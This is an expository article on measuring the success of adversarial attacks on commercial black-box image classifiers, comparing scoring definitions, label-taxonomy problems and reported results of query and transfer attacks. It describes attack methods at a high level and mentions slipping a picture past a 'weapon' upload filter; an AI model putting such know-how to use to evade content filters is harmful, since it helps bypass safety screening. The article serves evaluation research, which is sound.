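# Measuring the success of adversarial attacks on black-box classifiers with undisclosed labels

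## What a commercial image classifier returns, and what it keeps hidden

An image classifier is a program that returns one or more labels for what a picture shows. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the picture, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the program return a wrong label. Researchers have published these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, since at least 2013. They usually summarize an attack by its attack success rate, the share of altered pictures on which the attack worked.

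Measuring an attack's success rate requires a right answer to compare against. Much laboratory work takes the right answer from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs that each carry one label from a fixed list of 1,000. A classifier trained on ImageNet chooses from the same list, so the researcher only has to check whether two labels are identical. This check does not work for the image classification services that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others sell online, because they use their own label lists, which do not match ImageNet's and which some of the companies do not publish. Anyone who attacks such a service has to decide what counts as the right answer before reporting a success rate.

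### Attacking a classifier from outside

The original picture is the clean image, the altered version is the attacked image, and the classifier that the attacker wants to fool is the attacked classifier. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, keep the change small by setting a bound ε. For a clean image x, the attacked image x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε, so no pixel value may change by ε or more. Within that bound, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns the target label, a particular wrong answer that the attacker picks in advance. For example, if the attacker wants a cat to be classified as "teapot" and the classifier returns "dog", the targeted attack has failed.

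Someone with access to a classifier's internal parameters can calculate how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error the most. Customers of a commercial service can only send a picture and read the response, so they can't do this calculation. Researchers call this a black-box setting and have two ways of working in it.

One way to attack a black-box classifier is to send it many slightly different versions of a picture and use the changes in its scores to estimate how to change the pixels. The number of queries needed depends heavily on what the classifier returns. In the targeted attacks that Ilyas and colleagues ran on an ImageNet classifier, the median was 11,550 queries when the attacker could see the scores for all labels, 49,624 when the attacker could see only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million when the attacker could see only the top label.

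The other way is a transfer attack. The researcher makes the attacked images on a surrogate, a model the researcher controls, and sends them to the attacked classifier, hoping the same change fools both. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) did this for object recognition in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They combined surrogates and attack algorithms in 180 settings, applied each to the same 200 clean images, and sent the 36,000 attacked images to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud.

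Query attacks and transfer attacks both need a rule for success. A query attack runs until it succeeds or the query budget runs out, so the attacker must be able to recognise success during the attack. A transfer attack doesn't need the rule until someone counts the successes among the collected responses.

### What comes back

In the laboratory, a classifier usually returns a score for every label on its list, and the scores add up to one, so they have the form of probabilities. Commercial responses look different. In Google Cloud's example of label detection, the service returns Street (0.873), Snapshot (0.852), Town (0.848), Night (0.804) and Alley (0.713) for a night-time street scene, and these scores add up to about 4.09. A high score for one label does not lower the others because the labels are not mutually exclusive, and a picture can show both a street and the night.

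*AnnotateImageResponse*, Google Cloud's reference page for the response format, defines a label's score only as an overall score between 0 and 1, so it is unclear exactly what the score measures. The page also defines a second number, topicality, as how relevant a label is to the picture, but in the street example the two numbers are the same for every label. Scores also don't mean the same thing from one company to the next. Mao and colleagues found that Google and Amazon mostly gave high scores to the labels they returned, while Alibaba and Baidu gave low scores to many of theirs.

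Amazon Rekognition's *DetectLabels* operation returns a label along with all its ancestors in a hierarchy, so a car produces "Car", "Vehicle" and "Transportation" as separate entries. In an example from the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, a picture of a tulip yields "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each with a confidence of 99.0562. All three labels are correct, so a researcher who wants the classifier's top answer has to break a three-way tie.

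The length of the list varies as well. Rekognition by default returns every label with a confidence of at least 55 percent. Google returns at most ten unless the customer asks for another number, and Clarifai's *Prediction Parameters* gives a default of 20 and a maximum of 200 for the company's models. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that the classifier no longer detects the object. Even a drop in confidence from 56 to 54 percent would remove a correct label from Rekognition's default response. Customers can lower the cut-off, and a researcher who did so would record a different outcome for the same attacked image.

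Microsoft calls its labels tags and, according to its *Image tagging*, does not organize them into a taxonomy or inheritance hierarchy. In *VisualFeatures.Tags tag hierarcy & list of tags*, Zeemage Support (2025), a customer building a product on the service, complained that a picture could come back with "deer" but without "animal", or with "car" but without "vehicle". Falling back on the broader label to score an attack is therefore unsafe, because that label may be missing for reasons unrelated to the attack.

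### A zero and a baseball

Mao and colleagues reproduce two responses from Rekognition. For a picture of the digit zero, the service returned Text (97.2%), Number (96.5%) and Symbol (96.5%). For a picture of a baseball, it returned Sports (91.7%), Sphere (86.7%) and Baseball (78.9%). Neither picture had been attacked and both responses are correct, but a researcher who compared the top label with the picture's label in the public dataset would mark both as wrong.

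Mao and colleagues also use the zero to warn that cloud services may not produce meaningful output for the tiny, low-resolution pictures in some academic datasets. They may well be right, but all three labels are true of a zero, and low resolution does not explain why they are so general. We can't tell from the response alone whether the service has no label as specific as "zero" or has one and didn't use it.

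The two pictures illustrate separate problems. Mao and colleagues call the first "label inconsistency", meaning that the dataset's labels and the attacked classifier's labels do not correspond one to one. A service may have only narrower labels than the dataset, so it labels a picture from the class "weapon" as "gun" or "knife". It may also return a broader label, such as "sport" for a baseball. Label lists also differ between services, so a mapping worked out for Google does not carry over to Baidu.

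The other problem is that the service returns several labels with scores while the dataset gives only one, and the expected label can score fairly well without ranking first. Laboratory studies commonly handle this with top-k accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the dataset label is among the k highest-scoring labels. The baseball is an error with k = 1 but correct with k = 3, and the picture gives the researcher no basis for choosing k. No value of k helps with the zero, because "zero" does not appear anywhere in the response.

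A scoring rule can overstate or understate an attack's success. Suppose somebody alters the baseball picture and Rekognition returns the same three labels with the same scores. The attack has done nothing, but a rule that compares the top label with "baseball" will record a success because the top label is "Sports". A more lenient rule might count any response that includes "Baseball" as correct. If an attack then puts "Hamburger" at the top with 95 percent and leaves "Baseball" further down with 60 percent, the rule will record a failure, even though an application that acts on the top label would go badly wrong.

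Multiple predictions also mean that targeted success no longer implies untargeted success. When a classifier returns one label per image, a successful targeted attack also causes a misclassification. But a commercial classifier can return both the correct label and the target label, so, as Mao and colleagues point out, an attacked image may reach its target label without counting as misclassified.

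### How much the researcher knows about the labels

These problems are easier to work around the more a researcher can find out about the label taxonomy, which is the full set of labels a classifier can return and the relations between them (a basenji is a dog, for example). "Black box" is a loose term here because it also covers services that keep their parameters secret but publish their labels.

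Success is easiest to measure when the researchers supplied the labels. Some companies train a classifier on a customer's own data and host it, and the model returns the customer's labels. Papernot and colleagues, whom Ilyas and colleagues cite for attacking through a substitute model, supplied the training data for the hosted classifier they attacked. They knew its labels, the only information needed to score the attack, while the rest of the model was hidden from them. Google Cloud still directs customers who need particular labels to a product for training custom models. Success rates from this setting are easy to interpret, but they offer little guidance on how to score an attack on a ready-made service.

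Other services publish a taxonomy that differs from the dataset's. AWS (2021) announced on 16 July of that year that customers could download the complete list of Rekognition's labels, and its current documentation still refers readers to the full list, so only research from before that date faced an undisclosed taxonomy. Clarifai lets customers retrieve all the labels of a given model through its API, and says its general model has over 11,000. With such a list, a researcher can check whether the service has a label for "basenji". If it has none, "dog" is the best answer available, and there is no reason to count it as an error. Someone still has to decide which of the service's several thousand labels are acceptable for each label in the dataset. A published list is also accurate only for the period it describes, since services change their labels. AWS added over 600 to Rekognition in a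 single update.

Google's Cloud Vision belongs to a different group. Ilyas and colleagues described it in 2018 as a classifier with several thousand labels and no published list of them. The current documentation for label detection explains the fields of a response but does not list the labels either. Firebase's *Image Labeling*, a page from Google's platform for app developers, gives only the number of labels, more than 10,000. Each returned label has an identifier, and some identifiers lead to an entry in Google's database of entities. The entry can clarify what that label means but cannot reveal labels that have not been returned. Label detection is not among the discontinued features listed in Google Cloud's *Vision API 淘汰項目*, updated in July 2026.

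Mathew (2023), in *Google Cloud Vision API Class List*, tried to reconstruct Google's label list from outside. He sent the service more than 400,000 random pictures from the web, at a cost of several hundred dollars, and collected every label it returned. He thought he had found a large majority of the labels, but new ones were still appearing when he stopped. Coverage was uneven, with a label for the Chevrolet Corvair but none for the Toyota Camry. Mathew was writing for Nyckel, which sells a competing product, so he had an interest in complaining that Google publishes no list. The complaint does agree with what Google's own pages show. By comparison, Mao and colleagues used 200 clean images from ten classes, which can reveal only a small part of a taxonomy that 400,000 pictures did not exhaust.

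Microsoft falls between the two. Its *Image categorization* sets out a hierarchy of 86 categories and contrasts them with the thousands of tags that the same service can return. When Zeemage Support asked on Microsoft's forum in January 2025 for a full list of the tags, a moderator supplied none, suggested the 86 categories, and advised the customer to build a hierarchy by hand. The reply suggests that researchers should not count on getting a list, though one may exist. Microsoft has deprecated the service and will retire it on 25 September 2028, according to its *Quickstart*.

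When a service that does not publish its list of labels returns "dog" for a basenji, the researcher cannot tell from that response alone whether the classifier failed to recognise the breed or has no label for it. Systems that answer in free text, such as chatbots that accept pictures, have no list of labels to publish.

Unless the researcher supplied the labels, they need a substitute for the right answer. They can use the clean prediction, which is whatever the attacked classifier returned for the clean image. They can also translate the dataset labels by listing, for each one, the classifier's own labels that will count as correct, as Mao and colleagues did with what they call an equivalence dictionary. Or a person, or a program that compares the meanings of words, can judge whether the returned labels fit the image.

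## Three definitions of a successful attack

Even when the attacked classifier and the dataset share one list of labels, and the classifier returns a single label per image, researchers have to decide what to compare that label with, and they have not all made the same choice. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use by this choice. In its notation, h is the classifier and c is the truth, so h(x) is the label the classifier gives the clean image x, and c(x) is the correct label. The attacker turns x into x′, and the definitions differ in what they compare h(x′) with.

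Under the prediction-change definition, the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ h(x), meaning that the classifier labels the attacked image differently from the clean image. Under the corrupted-instance definition, it succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x), meaning that the classifier's label for the attacked image differs from the true label of the clean image. This definition treats the attacked image as a corrupted copy from which the classifier should recover the original's label. Under the error-region definition, the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), meaning that the classifier's label for the attacked image differs from that image's own true label. The attacker has to move the image into the error region, which is the set of all inputs the classifier mislabels.

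An ordinary successful attack meets all three definitions. For example, the classifier labels a photograph of a basenji "basenji", the attacker alters the photograph invisibly, and the label changes to "fox". The definitions give different results when the classifier was wrong to begin with, or when the alteration changes what the picture shows.

| True label, clean → attacked | Classifier's answer, clean → attacked | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
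|---|---|---|---|---|
| basenji → basenji | basenji → fox | success | success | success |
| basenji → basenji | fox → fox | failure | success | success |
| basenji → basenji | fox → basenji | success | failure | failure |
| 3 → 5 | 3 → 3 | failure | failure | success |
| 3 → 5 | 3 → 5 | success | success | failure |

If the classifier answers "fox" both times, the attack has changed nothing, but it counts as a success under two of the definitions because the answer is still wrong. If the answer changes from "fox" to "basenji", the attack has corrected a mistake, yet it succeeds under the prediction-change definition. In the last two rows, the attacker has redrawn a handwritten 3 as a 5. A classifier that still answers 3 is now wrong, but the attack succeeds only under the error-region definition. If the classifier answers 5, it is right, and the attack still counts as a success under the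 other two definitions.

### What each definition assumes

The prediction-change definition does not use true labels, which makes it attractive for testing a black box. But a changed answer implies a mistake only under two assumptions that Diochnos and colleagues spell out. The first is initial correctness, h(x) = c(x), meaning that the classifier was right about the clean image. The second, which they call truth proximity, is that c(x) = c(x′) for every x′ close to x, so a small change never alters the true label. The corrupted-instance definition does not require initial correctness but still relies on truth proximity. The error-region definition needs neither assumption, but applying it requires knowing c(x′), the true label of the altered image.

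When both assumptions hold, h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label, so the three definitions must agree. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino et al., 2026) calls them nearly equivalent in practice, because classifiers are usually accurate and the changes are usually small. That is a fair description of the paper's experiments, which trained and tested classifiers on the same 10, 15 or 30 classes, but it is much less certain to be true of a commercial service.

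Diochnos and colleagues use a toy problem to show that the definitions can disagree even when a classifier is highly accurate. Each input is a string of 100 bits, and its true label is 1 if certain bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. A simple learning algorithm starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits to be 1, then drops any bit that is 0 in a training string labelled 1. If the true rule involves 20 bits, only about one random string in a million satisfies it, so the 7,232 training strings almost never include one labelled 1, and the algorithm almost always keeps all 100 bits. The learned rule is then wrong, but it labels almost every string correctly because both rules give nearly every string the label 0.

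An attacker has to flip every zero in the string, about 50 bits on average, to change the classifier's answer from 0 to 1. The classifier therefore looks very robust under both the prediction-change and the corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, an attack needs only about 10 flips, because they make the true label 1 while the classifier still answers 0. Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error-region definition should be the default. Bit strings are very different from photographs, and this example is constructed so that a few flips can change the true label. Still, it shows that truth proximity, rather than accuracy, is sometimes the assumption to worry about.

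Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that truth proximity can fail on real images, the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but the classifier still labels it 3. They also tested a classifier proven to keep the original, correct label on 87 percent of the test digits after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks within that bound can therefore succeed on at most 13 percent of the test set under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definition. The researchers then altered digits within the same bound so that people would read them differently. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 60 percent of the images altered by an algorithm and 12 percent of those altered by hand.

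A change of 0.4 per pixel is very large, and Tramèr and colleagues used digits because no other vision task had classifiers that could withstand changes of that size. When a colour photograph is altered in a way nobody can see, truth proximity is a reasonable assumption, and the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions will nearly always agree. The assumption becomes less reasonable as the attacker is allowed larger changes. The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it alters what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same measured size left the goldfinch recognisable.

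### Why researchers rarely measure the error region

A dataset includes labels only for clean images, so someone has to label every attacked image before the error-region definition can be applied. For this reason, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) call it "typically not measurable" in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. Tramèr and colleagues got these labels by showing the altered digits to a panel of people. They counted the true label as changed only if more than 70 percent of the panel agreed on a new one. Their formal definition also has a "garbage class" for images that nobody could sensibly label. This was feasible for about a hundred digits per type of attack, but they still used one set of attacked images for all the classifiers they tested, mainly because human labels are expensive.

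Success is even harder to judge for query attacks, because consulting a panel of people after each of several thousand queries would be infeasible. In practice, the attacker compares h(x′) with a label fixed in advance.

Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other definitions may serve as approximations when c(x′) is unknown, but they want to separate the definition of risk from the methods for estimating it. That separation is useful here because the error-region definition matches what most people mean by fooling a classifier, while the corrupted-instance and prediction-change rules define successes that a researcher can count. Wang and colleagues chose the corrupted-instance definition, partly because a network that gives the same wrong answer to every input would appear perfectly robust under the prediction-change rule, since its prediction never changes.

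### Counting successes among 1,000 images

If we grant truth proximity, the definitions differ only in how they treat images the classifier got wrong before the attack. To calculate how much these images matter, suppose we attack every image in a set. Let *a* be the share that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, and *p* the share of those that it labels wrongly afterwards. Among the images it got wrong before the attack, let *q* be the share that it still gets wrong afterwards, and *r* the share whose label changes, whether to the right label or to another wrong one.

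If the classifier labels an image correctly before the attack, h(x) = c(x), so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance rules agree. These images add ap to both rates. Initially misclassified images make up a share 1 − a of the total, and they add (1 − a)q to the corrupted-instance rate and (1 − a)r to the prediction-change rate. The conditional success rate excludes them from both the numerator and the denominator, so it equals p.

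Let a = 0.8, p = 0.5, q = 0.9 and r = 0.4, and suppose there are 1,000 images. The classifier initially labels 800 correctly, and the attack causes it to mislabel 400 of those. Of the 200 images it initially mislabels, the attack changes 20 to the correct label and 60 to a different wrong label, and leaves 120 unchanged. The corrupted-instance rule therefore counts 400 + 180 = 580 successes, and the prediction-change rule counts 400 + 80 = 480.

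| Rate | Formula | After the attack | With no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted instance | ap + (1 − a)q | 58% | 20% |
| Prediction change | ap + (1 − a)r | 48% | 0% |
| Conditional | p | 50% | 0% |

For the last column, the researcher sends the clean images again. If the classifier gives the same answers as before, p and r are 0 and q is 1. The corrupted-instance rate is then 1 − a, or 20 percent here. This is the clean failure rate, the share of clean images that a scoring rule counts as wrong with no attack. Diochnos and colleagues derive the same pattern for their bit strings. When the attacker may flip no bits, the prediction-change risk is zero and the corrupted-instance risk equals the classifier's ordinary error. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that under the error-region definition, too, a perturbation of zero is adversarial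 if the classifier gets the clean image wrong.

The gap between the corrupted-instance and prediction-change rates is (1 − a)(q − r), so it cannot exceed 1 − a. For a classifier that is right 98 percent of the time, the gap is at most two percentage points, which is why laboratory researchers can often ignore which rate they use. At 30 percent accuracy, the gap can reach 70 points.

A high clean failure rate can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. Suppose one classifier is right on 95 percent of the clean images and an attack fools it on 30 percent of those, while another is right on 60 percent and the attack fools it on 10 percent of those. If the attack leaves the initially misclassified images unchanged, the corrupted-instance rates are 33.5 and 46 percent, so the second classifier appears more vulnerable even though the attack fools it less often.

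The corrupted-instance rate is still useful to someone who acts on a classifier's answers, because it measures how often they are wrong under attack, whatever the cause. But it doesn't isolate the attack's effect. Diochnos and colleagues describe a definition by Suggala and colleagues that addresses this by subtracting the risk without an attack from the risk with one. In the worked example, this would give 58 − 20 = 38 percent. The result is the net increase in errors, which is 400 new mistakes minus the 20 existing ones that the attack corrected.

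The more common remedy is the conditional rate, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use to separate the attack's effect from errors the classifier makes anyway. *SoundBreak* (2026), which studies attacks that alter only the audio input to models that also take in images and text, does the same so that the models' ordinary errors do not inflate the result. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a reason specific to tests of defences. A defence can lower a classifier's accuracy on clean images, and the corrupted-instance rule would make that loss look like extra success for the attacker. The paper therefore counts an image only if the classifier labelled the original correctly.

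*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) instead divides the number of successfully attacked images by the number of all test images. It treats the result as robust accuracy (the share of images that a classifier still gets right under attack) from the attacker's perspective. The two measures are equivalent only if images that were misclassified before the attack count as successes.

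Readers can convert between these conventions, but only if a paper also reports clean accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state that accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the conditional success rate. In the worked example that is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, which leaves 60 percent wrong rather than the 58 percent in the table. The figures differ because they attack only the images the classifier got right, so the attack can't correct any of the others.

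The conditional rate also has drawbacks. To select the images, a researcher still has to determine the correct answer for each one. The rate can also rest on very few images: if only 20 out of 200 clean images are classified correctly, each one moves the result by five percentage points. And if two services classify different images correctly, their conditional rates describe different sets of photographs, so part of any difference between the rates may come from the photographs.

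### The fooling rate

Some papers report a "fooling rate" instead of a success rate. The term became common through work on universal perturbations, where the attacker computes one fixed pattern of changes and adds it to every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defines the fooling ratio as the proportion of images whose predicted label changes when the pattern is added. In the notation used here, that is the share with h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the fooling rate is a prediction-change measure. The paper tests the patterns on the 50,000 images of an ImageNet validation set, but neither the formula nor the procedure for computing the pattern uses the dataset's labels. The procedure works through a set of images and adjusts the pattern for each one whose predicted label has not yet changed.

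When no pixel value could change by more than 10 (the brightest pixel of an average image is around 250), the fooling ratio was 93.7 percent for the VGG-F network and 78.9 percent for GoogLeNet. The paper describes these results as misclassification, which is nearly correct for the highest figures. Suppose, for illustration, that VGG-F got 30 percent of the clean images wrong. Even if all of those labels changed, the images it got right, which make up 70 percent of the total, must include at least 63.7 percent of the total whose labels also changed. The conditional success rate would then be at least 91 percent.

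A lower fooling rate is compatible with a much wider range of conditional success rates. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern for GoogLeNet and applied it to a different network, VGG-16, the fooling rate was 39.2 percent. If we again assume that the network misclassified 30 percent of the images before the attack, the conditional success rate could be anywhere from 13 to 56 percent, depending on how many of the changed labels were already wrong. Attacks on a classifier the researcher does not control tend to have middling fooling rates like this one, so the choice of definition matters most for them.

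Some later papers kept the original meaning. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) defines the fooling rate by f(x) ≠ f(x + δ), where f is the classifier and δ the added pattern. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) extends it to tasks other than classification with a generalized fooling rate, which is explicitly independent of the ground truth. For classification, this rate is one minus the top-1 accuracy of the predictions on attacked inputs, with the clean predictions in place of the true labels, so the prediction-change rule treats the classifier's original answer as correct.

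Other papers use the same term with different meanings. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against object recognition in radar images, cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the term but defines it as the conditional success rate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives two more definitions. Its glossary defines the term as the percentage of images that the attacked classifier gets wrong. Its evaluation section defines it as Q/P, where P is the number of attacked images that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the attacked classifier.

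Q/P uses another denominator, the number of attacked images that fool the surrogate. If 600 of 1,000 attacked images fool the surrogate and 240 of those also fool the attacked classifier, Q/P is 40 percent, although the attacker sent 1,000 images to get those 240 successes. The ratio is a sensible measure of how well attacks transfer, but it predicts an attacker's success rate poorly unless the attacker discards the images that fail on the surrogate before sending any. Readers therefore have to check which formula a reported "fooling rate" uses.

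### When the right label is not on the list

So far we have assumed that h(x′) and c(x) come from the same list of labels. Mao and colleagues start from the prediction-change definition when they explain transfer attacks, and remark that the surrogate and the attacked classifier typically share the same labels. The cloud services they tested are an exception.

If the classifier has no label "basenji", then h(x′) ≠ "basenji" is true of every answer it can give. In the formulas, a is 0 and q is 1, so the corrupted-instance rate for basenjis is 100 percent with any attack or none. The conditional success rate becomes zero divided by zero. The error-region definition with dataset labels does not help, because no answer can equal c(x′) either. Only the prediction-change rule still works, since it compares two answers from the same classifier.

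A real test set probably mixes labels the service has with labels it lacks, which makes the effect of the mismatch harder to spot. Suppose a test set has ten equally common classes, and the service has no exact equivalent for four of them. The service labels the other six perfectly and gives correct but broader labels for the four, such as "dog" for a basenji. Its clean failure rate is 40 percent, even though it has made no mistakes. If an attack then makes half of the answers in the six classes wrong and doesn't affect the other four, the corrupted-instance rate is 70 percent, although the attack has spoiled only 30 percent of the answers.

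The conditional rate is 50 percent, which is correct for the six classes but excludes the other four, where the attack had no effect. Sending the clean images first will reveal the 40 percent clean failure rate, and researchers have measured such rates this way on Google Cloud Vision. But that rate alone doesn't show whether the failures come from missing labels or a bad classifier.

The equality test therefore has to be replaced with a looser one. Let R(x) be everything the classifier returns for the image x, which may be several labels with scores, and let A(R, t) be true when the response R is acceptable for the true label t. An attack then succeeds under the corrupted-instance rule if A(R(x′), c(x)) is false. The clean failure rate is the share of images for which A(R(x), c(x)) is false, and the conditional success rate is the share of the remaining images on which the attack succeeds.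 The arithmetic of a, p and q does not change. If the classifier returns one label from the dataset's own list, A can mean "is the same label as", which gives the original definitions.

Unlike equality, acceptability need not be symmetric. "Dog" is a true answer for a picture whose dataset label is "basenji", but "basenji" may be false for a picture labelled "dog", because the dog may be a poodle. In the second case, the labels alone are not enough to judge the answer, and someone has to look at the picture. The relation can also be stricter or more lenient, which changes the success rate. Suppose a classifier that has both labels answers "basenji" to the clean image and "dog" to the attacked one. A researcher who accepts "dog" records a failed attack, while one who requires the breed records a success. The attacker has succeeded if the goal was to hide the breed, but not if it was to hide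 the dog.

The equivalence dictionary, the human judge and the clean prediction can each supply A. A dictionary accepts any response that contains a listed label, and may also set a condition on the label's rank or score. A judge who looks at the clean image applies the corrupted-instance definition. One who looks at the attacked image, as the panel of Tramèr and colleagues did, applies the error-region definition.

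Another definition uses the clean prediction, R(x), in place of the truth, so a response is acceptable if it matches R(x). The clean failure rate is then zero by construction, no matter how many clean responses were wrong. This definition also doesn't specify when two lists of scored labels match. Researchers who attack real services have often compared only the top label.

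## Comparing with the classifier's own answer to the clean image

A researcher who can't see a service's label list can still record its answer to a clean image and check whether the attacked image gets a different one. This is the prediction-change rule. When a service returns several labels at once, the researcher has to decide which part of the response must change. Published attacks on commercial services between 2019 and 2024 used three versions of the rule: the top label has to change, the original top three labels have to disappear, or one chosen word has to leave the top five.

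### Which labels have to change

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, used the top-label version on Google Cloud Vision. Their attack, TREMBA, trains a network on surrogates to produce promising changes, then queries the attacked classifier to choose among them. An attack succeeded as soon as any other label ranked first. Because the service was expensive to query, they tried only 10 ImageNet images, with at most 500 queries for each. TREMBA succeeded on nine of them, after 8 queries on average, while five other attacks each succeeded on two to seven. With so few images, the 90 percent success rate is a rough estimate, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval from about 55 percent to nearly 100.

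Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, adopted the same rule for their attack, BASES. It makes attacked images on 20 surrogates at once and uses the service's answers to adjust each surrogate's weight. They selected 100 images that Google Cloud Vision classified correctly, and BASES changed the top label on 91 of them with an average of 2.9 queries per image.

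The top-label rule also works for transfer attacks. *StyLess* (2023) reports a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a single surrogate and no feedback from Google's service. An existing combination of methods changed the service's top label on 75.6 percent of the images, and the new method raised this to 85.2 percent. The paper compares with the service's prediction for the clean image because the service does not support all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

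Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) set a harder test in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack, SimBA, makes a small random change to the image, keeps it if the classifier's confidence falls, and tries another. Google returns scores only for its top labels, so the researchers tracked the highest score among the clean image's top three labels and tried to remove all three from the response. SimBA succeeded on about 70 percent of 50 random images within 5,000 queries.

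Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) adopted this top-three rule in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* to evaluate their attack, PPBA. They also used 50 randomly selected images and reported a success rate of 84 percent, with an average of 314 queries per successful attack. In one example, the top three labels for a photograph of a panda all related to pandas and scored above 95 percent. The attack removed every panda label. Other researchers have applied the top-three rule to Imagga, a tagging service that covers more than 3,000 kinds of everyday object. They tried 11 attacks on 20 ImageNet images, and the best one removed all three labels from 17 of them.

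Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PuriDefense*, sent Google one photograph of a dog and counted an altered version as adversarial if "dog" was no longer among the top five labels. Their attack began with a heavily altered picture that already met this condition, then used up to 2,500 queries to bring it closer to the original, until the difference was almost imperceptible. Because this kind of attack starts from a picture that already counts as adversarial, the scoring rule affects how large the final change has to be rather than how often the attack works.

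Guo, Gardner and colleagues faced the same complication when they compared SimBA with an attack that also starts from a large change. They counted that attack as successful on Google only if its final change was no larger than the largest change in any successful SimBA run. It succeeded 25 percent of the time under this condition, so the figure depends on SimBA's results as well as its own.

An attack that removes the original top three labels has also changed the top label, so the top-three rule is the stricter of the two. But in some cases it tests for the wrong things, as an example from Guo, Gardner and colleagues shows. For a clean photograph of camera equipment, Google returned Camera Accessory (87%), Product (82%), Hardware (67%), Optical Instrument (66%), Camera Lens (61%) and Gun (61%), with Weapon (53%) further down. For the attacked image it returned Weapon and Gun (94% each),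 followed by Firearm, Air Gun, Trigger, Optical Instrument, Airsoft Gun and Rifle. The original top three were gone, so the attack counted as a success under this rule.

"Product" and "Hardware" describe a gun about as well as they describe a camera. If "Product" had stayed in the response, the attack would have counted as a failure under the top-three rule, even with "Weapon" in first place at 94 percent. The clean response already contained "Gun" and "Weapon", so the attack strengthened a mistake the service was already making, and none of the three rules accounts for that.

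The top-three rule also depends on the classifier's cut-off for returning labels. No label in either list scores below 51 percent, which suggests a cut-off near 50. If so, "Hardware" only had to fall from 67 percent to just under 50 to count as removed. A researcher who could see lower scores might have found all three original labels still on the list.

### The case for using the clean prediction

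Comparing with the clean prediction requires no label taxonomy or annotators, so a program can apply the rule to thousands of responses, including those that arrive during a query attack. Nobody has to build a separate dictionary for each service or revise it when the service changes its labels.

This comparison also gives a score for every image, including a photo of a basenji that the service can only label "dog". The test set can therefore include subjects that the service labels only in broad terms, and researchers can test two services on the same photographs.

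The strongest argument for this comparison is that it isolates the attacker's effect, because the clean response is an estimate of what the service would have returned if nobody had tampered with the image.

Some attackers also only want to change the answer. Suppose a website blocks uploads that a service labels "weapon". Someone trying to get a picture past the filter needs that label to disappear and doesn't care whether its replacement is accurate. A rule that checks whether "weapon" is still among the returned labels fits this case better than the top-label rule, because the filter may act on a label in any position.

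All of this supports using the classifier's answer to the clean image as a baseline for measuring change. Most papers, however, present the resulting rate as evidence that attacks fool commercial classifiers. That claim also requires the new answer to be worse than the old one and the attack to have caused the change.

### When the new answer is no worse

The most obvious problem is that a change to a synonym or a broader term counts as a success. The top label can change from "dog" to "canine", or from "basenji" to "dog", without any error by the classifier. Large label lists make such changes easy. In the attacked camera response, five of the eight labels name some kind of gun, and replacing one with another at the top of the list would satisfy the top-label rule.

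A researcher who defends the rule by saying that some applications depend on the exact word should name the application. The general fix is to check whether the old and new labels are related in meaning, but this requires the human or automatic judge that using the clean prediction was supposed to avoid. The top-three rule offers partial protection without a judge because a single synonym is not enough to count as a success, though three related labels can still replace the original three.

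Near ties cause a different kind of false success. In Google's street example, the top two labels were 0.021 apart. If the first score falls by 0.011 and the second rises by the same amount, the top label changes, although the response as a whole barely changes. When scores are exactly equal, as they were for Rekognition's tulip, the top label may depend only on the order in which the program lists the labels.

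A researcher could fix this by requiring a margin, counting a success only if the original top label ends up at least, say, ten points below the new one, and treating closer labels as tied. The size of the margin is a judgment call, but repeated queries with unattacked images can show how much the scores vary without an attack. The top-three rule ignores changes of order among the original three labels, but it is sensitive at the cut-off, where a one-point drop can remove a label.

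The third difficulty is that the classifier's answer to the clean image may itself be wrong. An attack that corrects the error then counts as a success under this rule. So does an attack that replaces it with another error, although the application was already receiving bad information.

A researcher can find out how much this matters by reading the clean responses and marking the wrong ones. One person could do this for a test of 10, 20 or 50 images in well under a day, so avoiding the annotation work is not a good reason to skip it. For 1,000 images, a random sample would give a usable estimate of the error rate.

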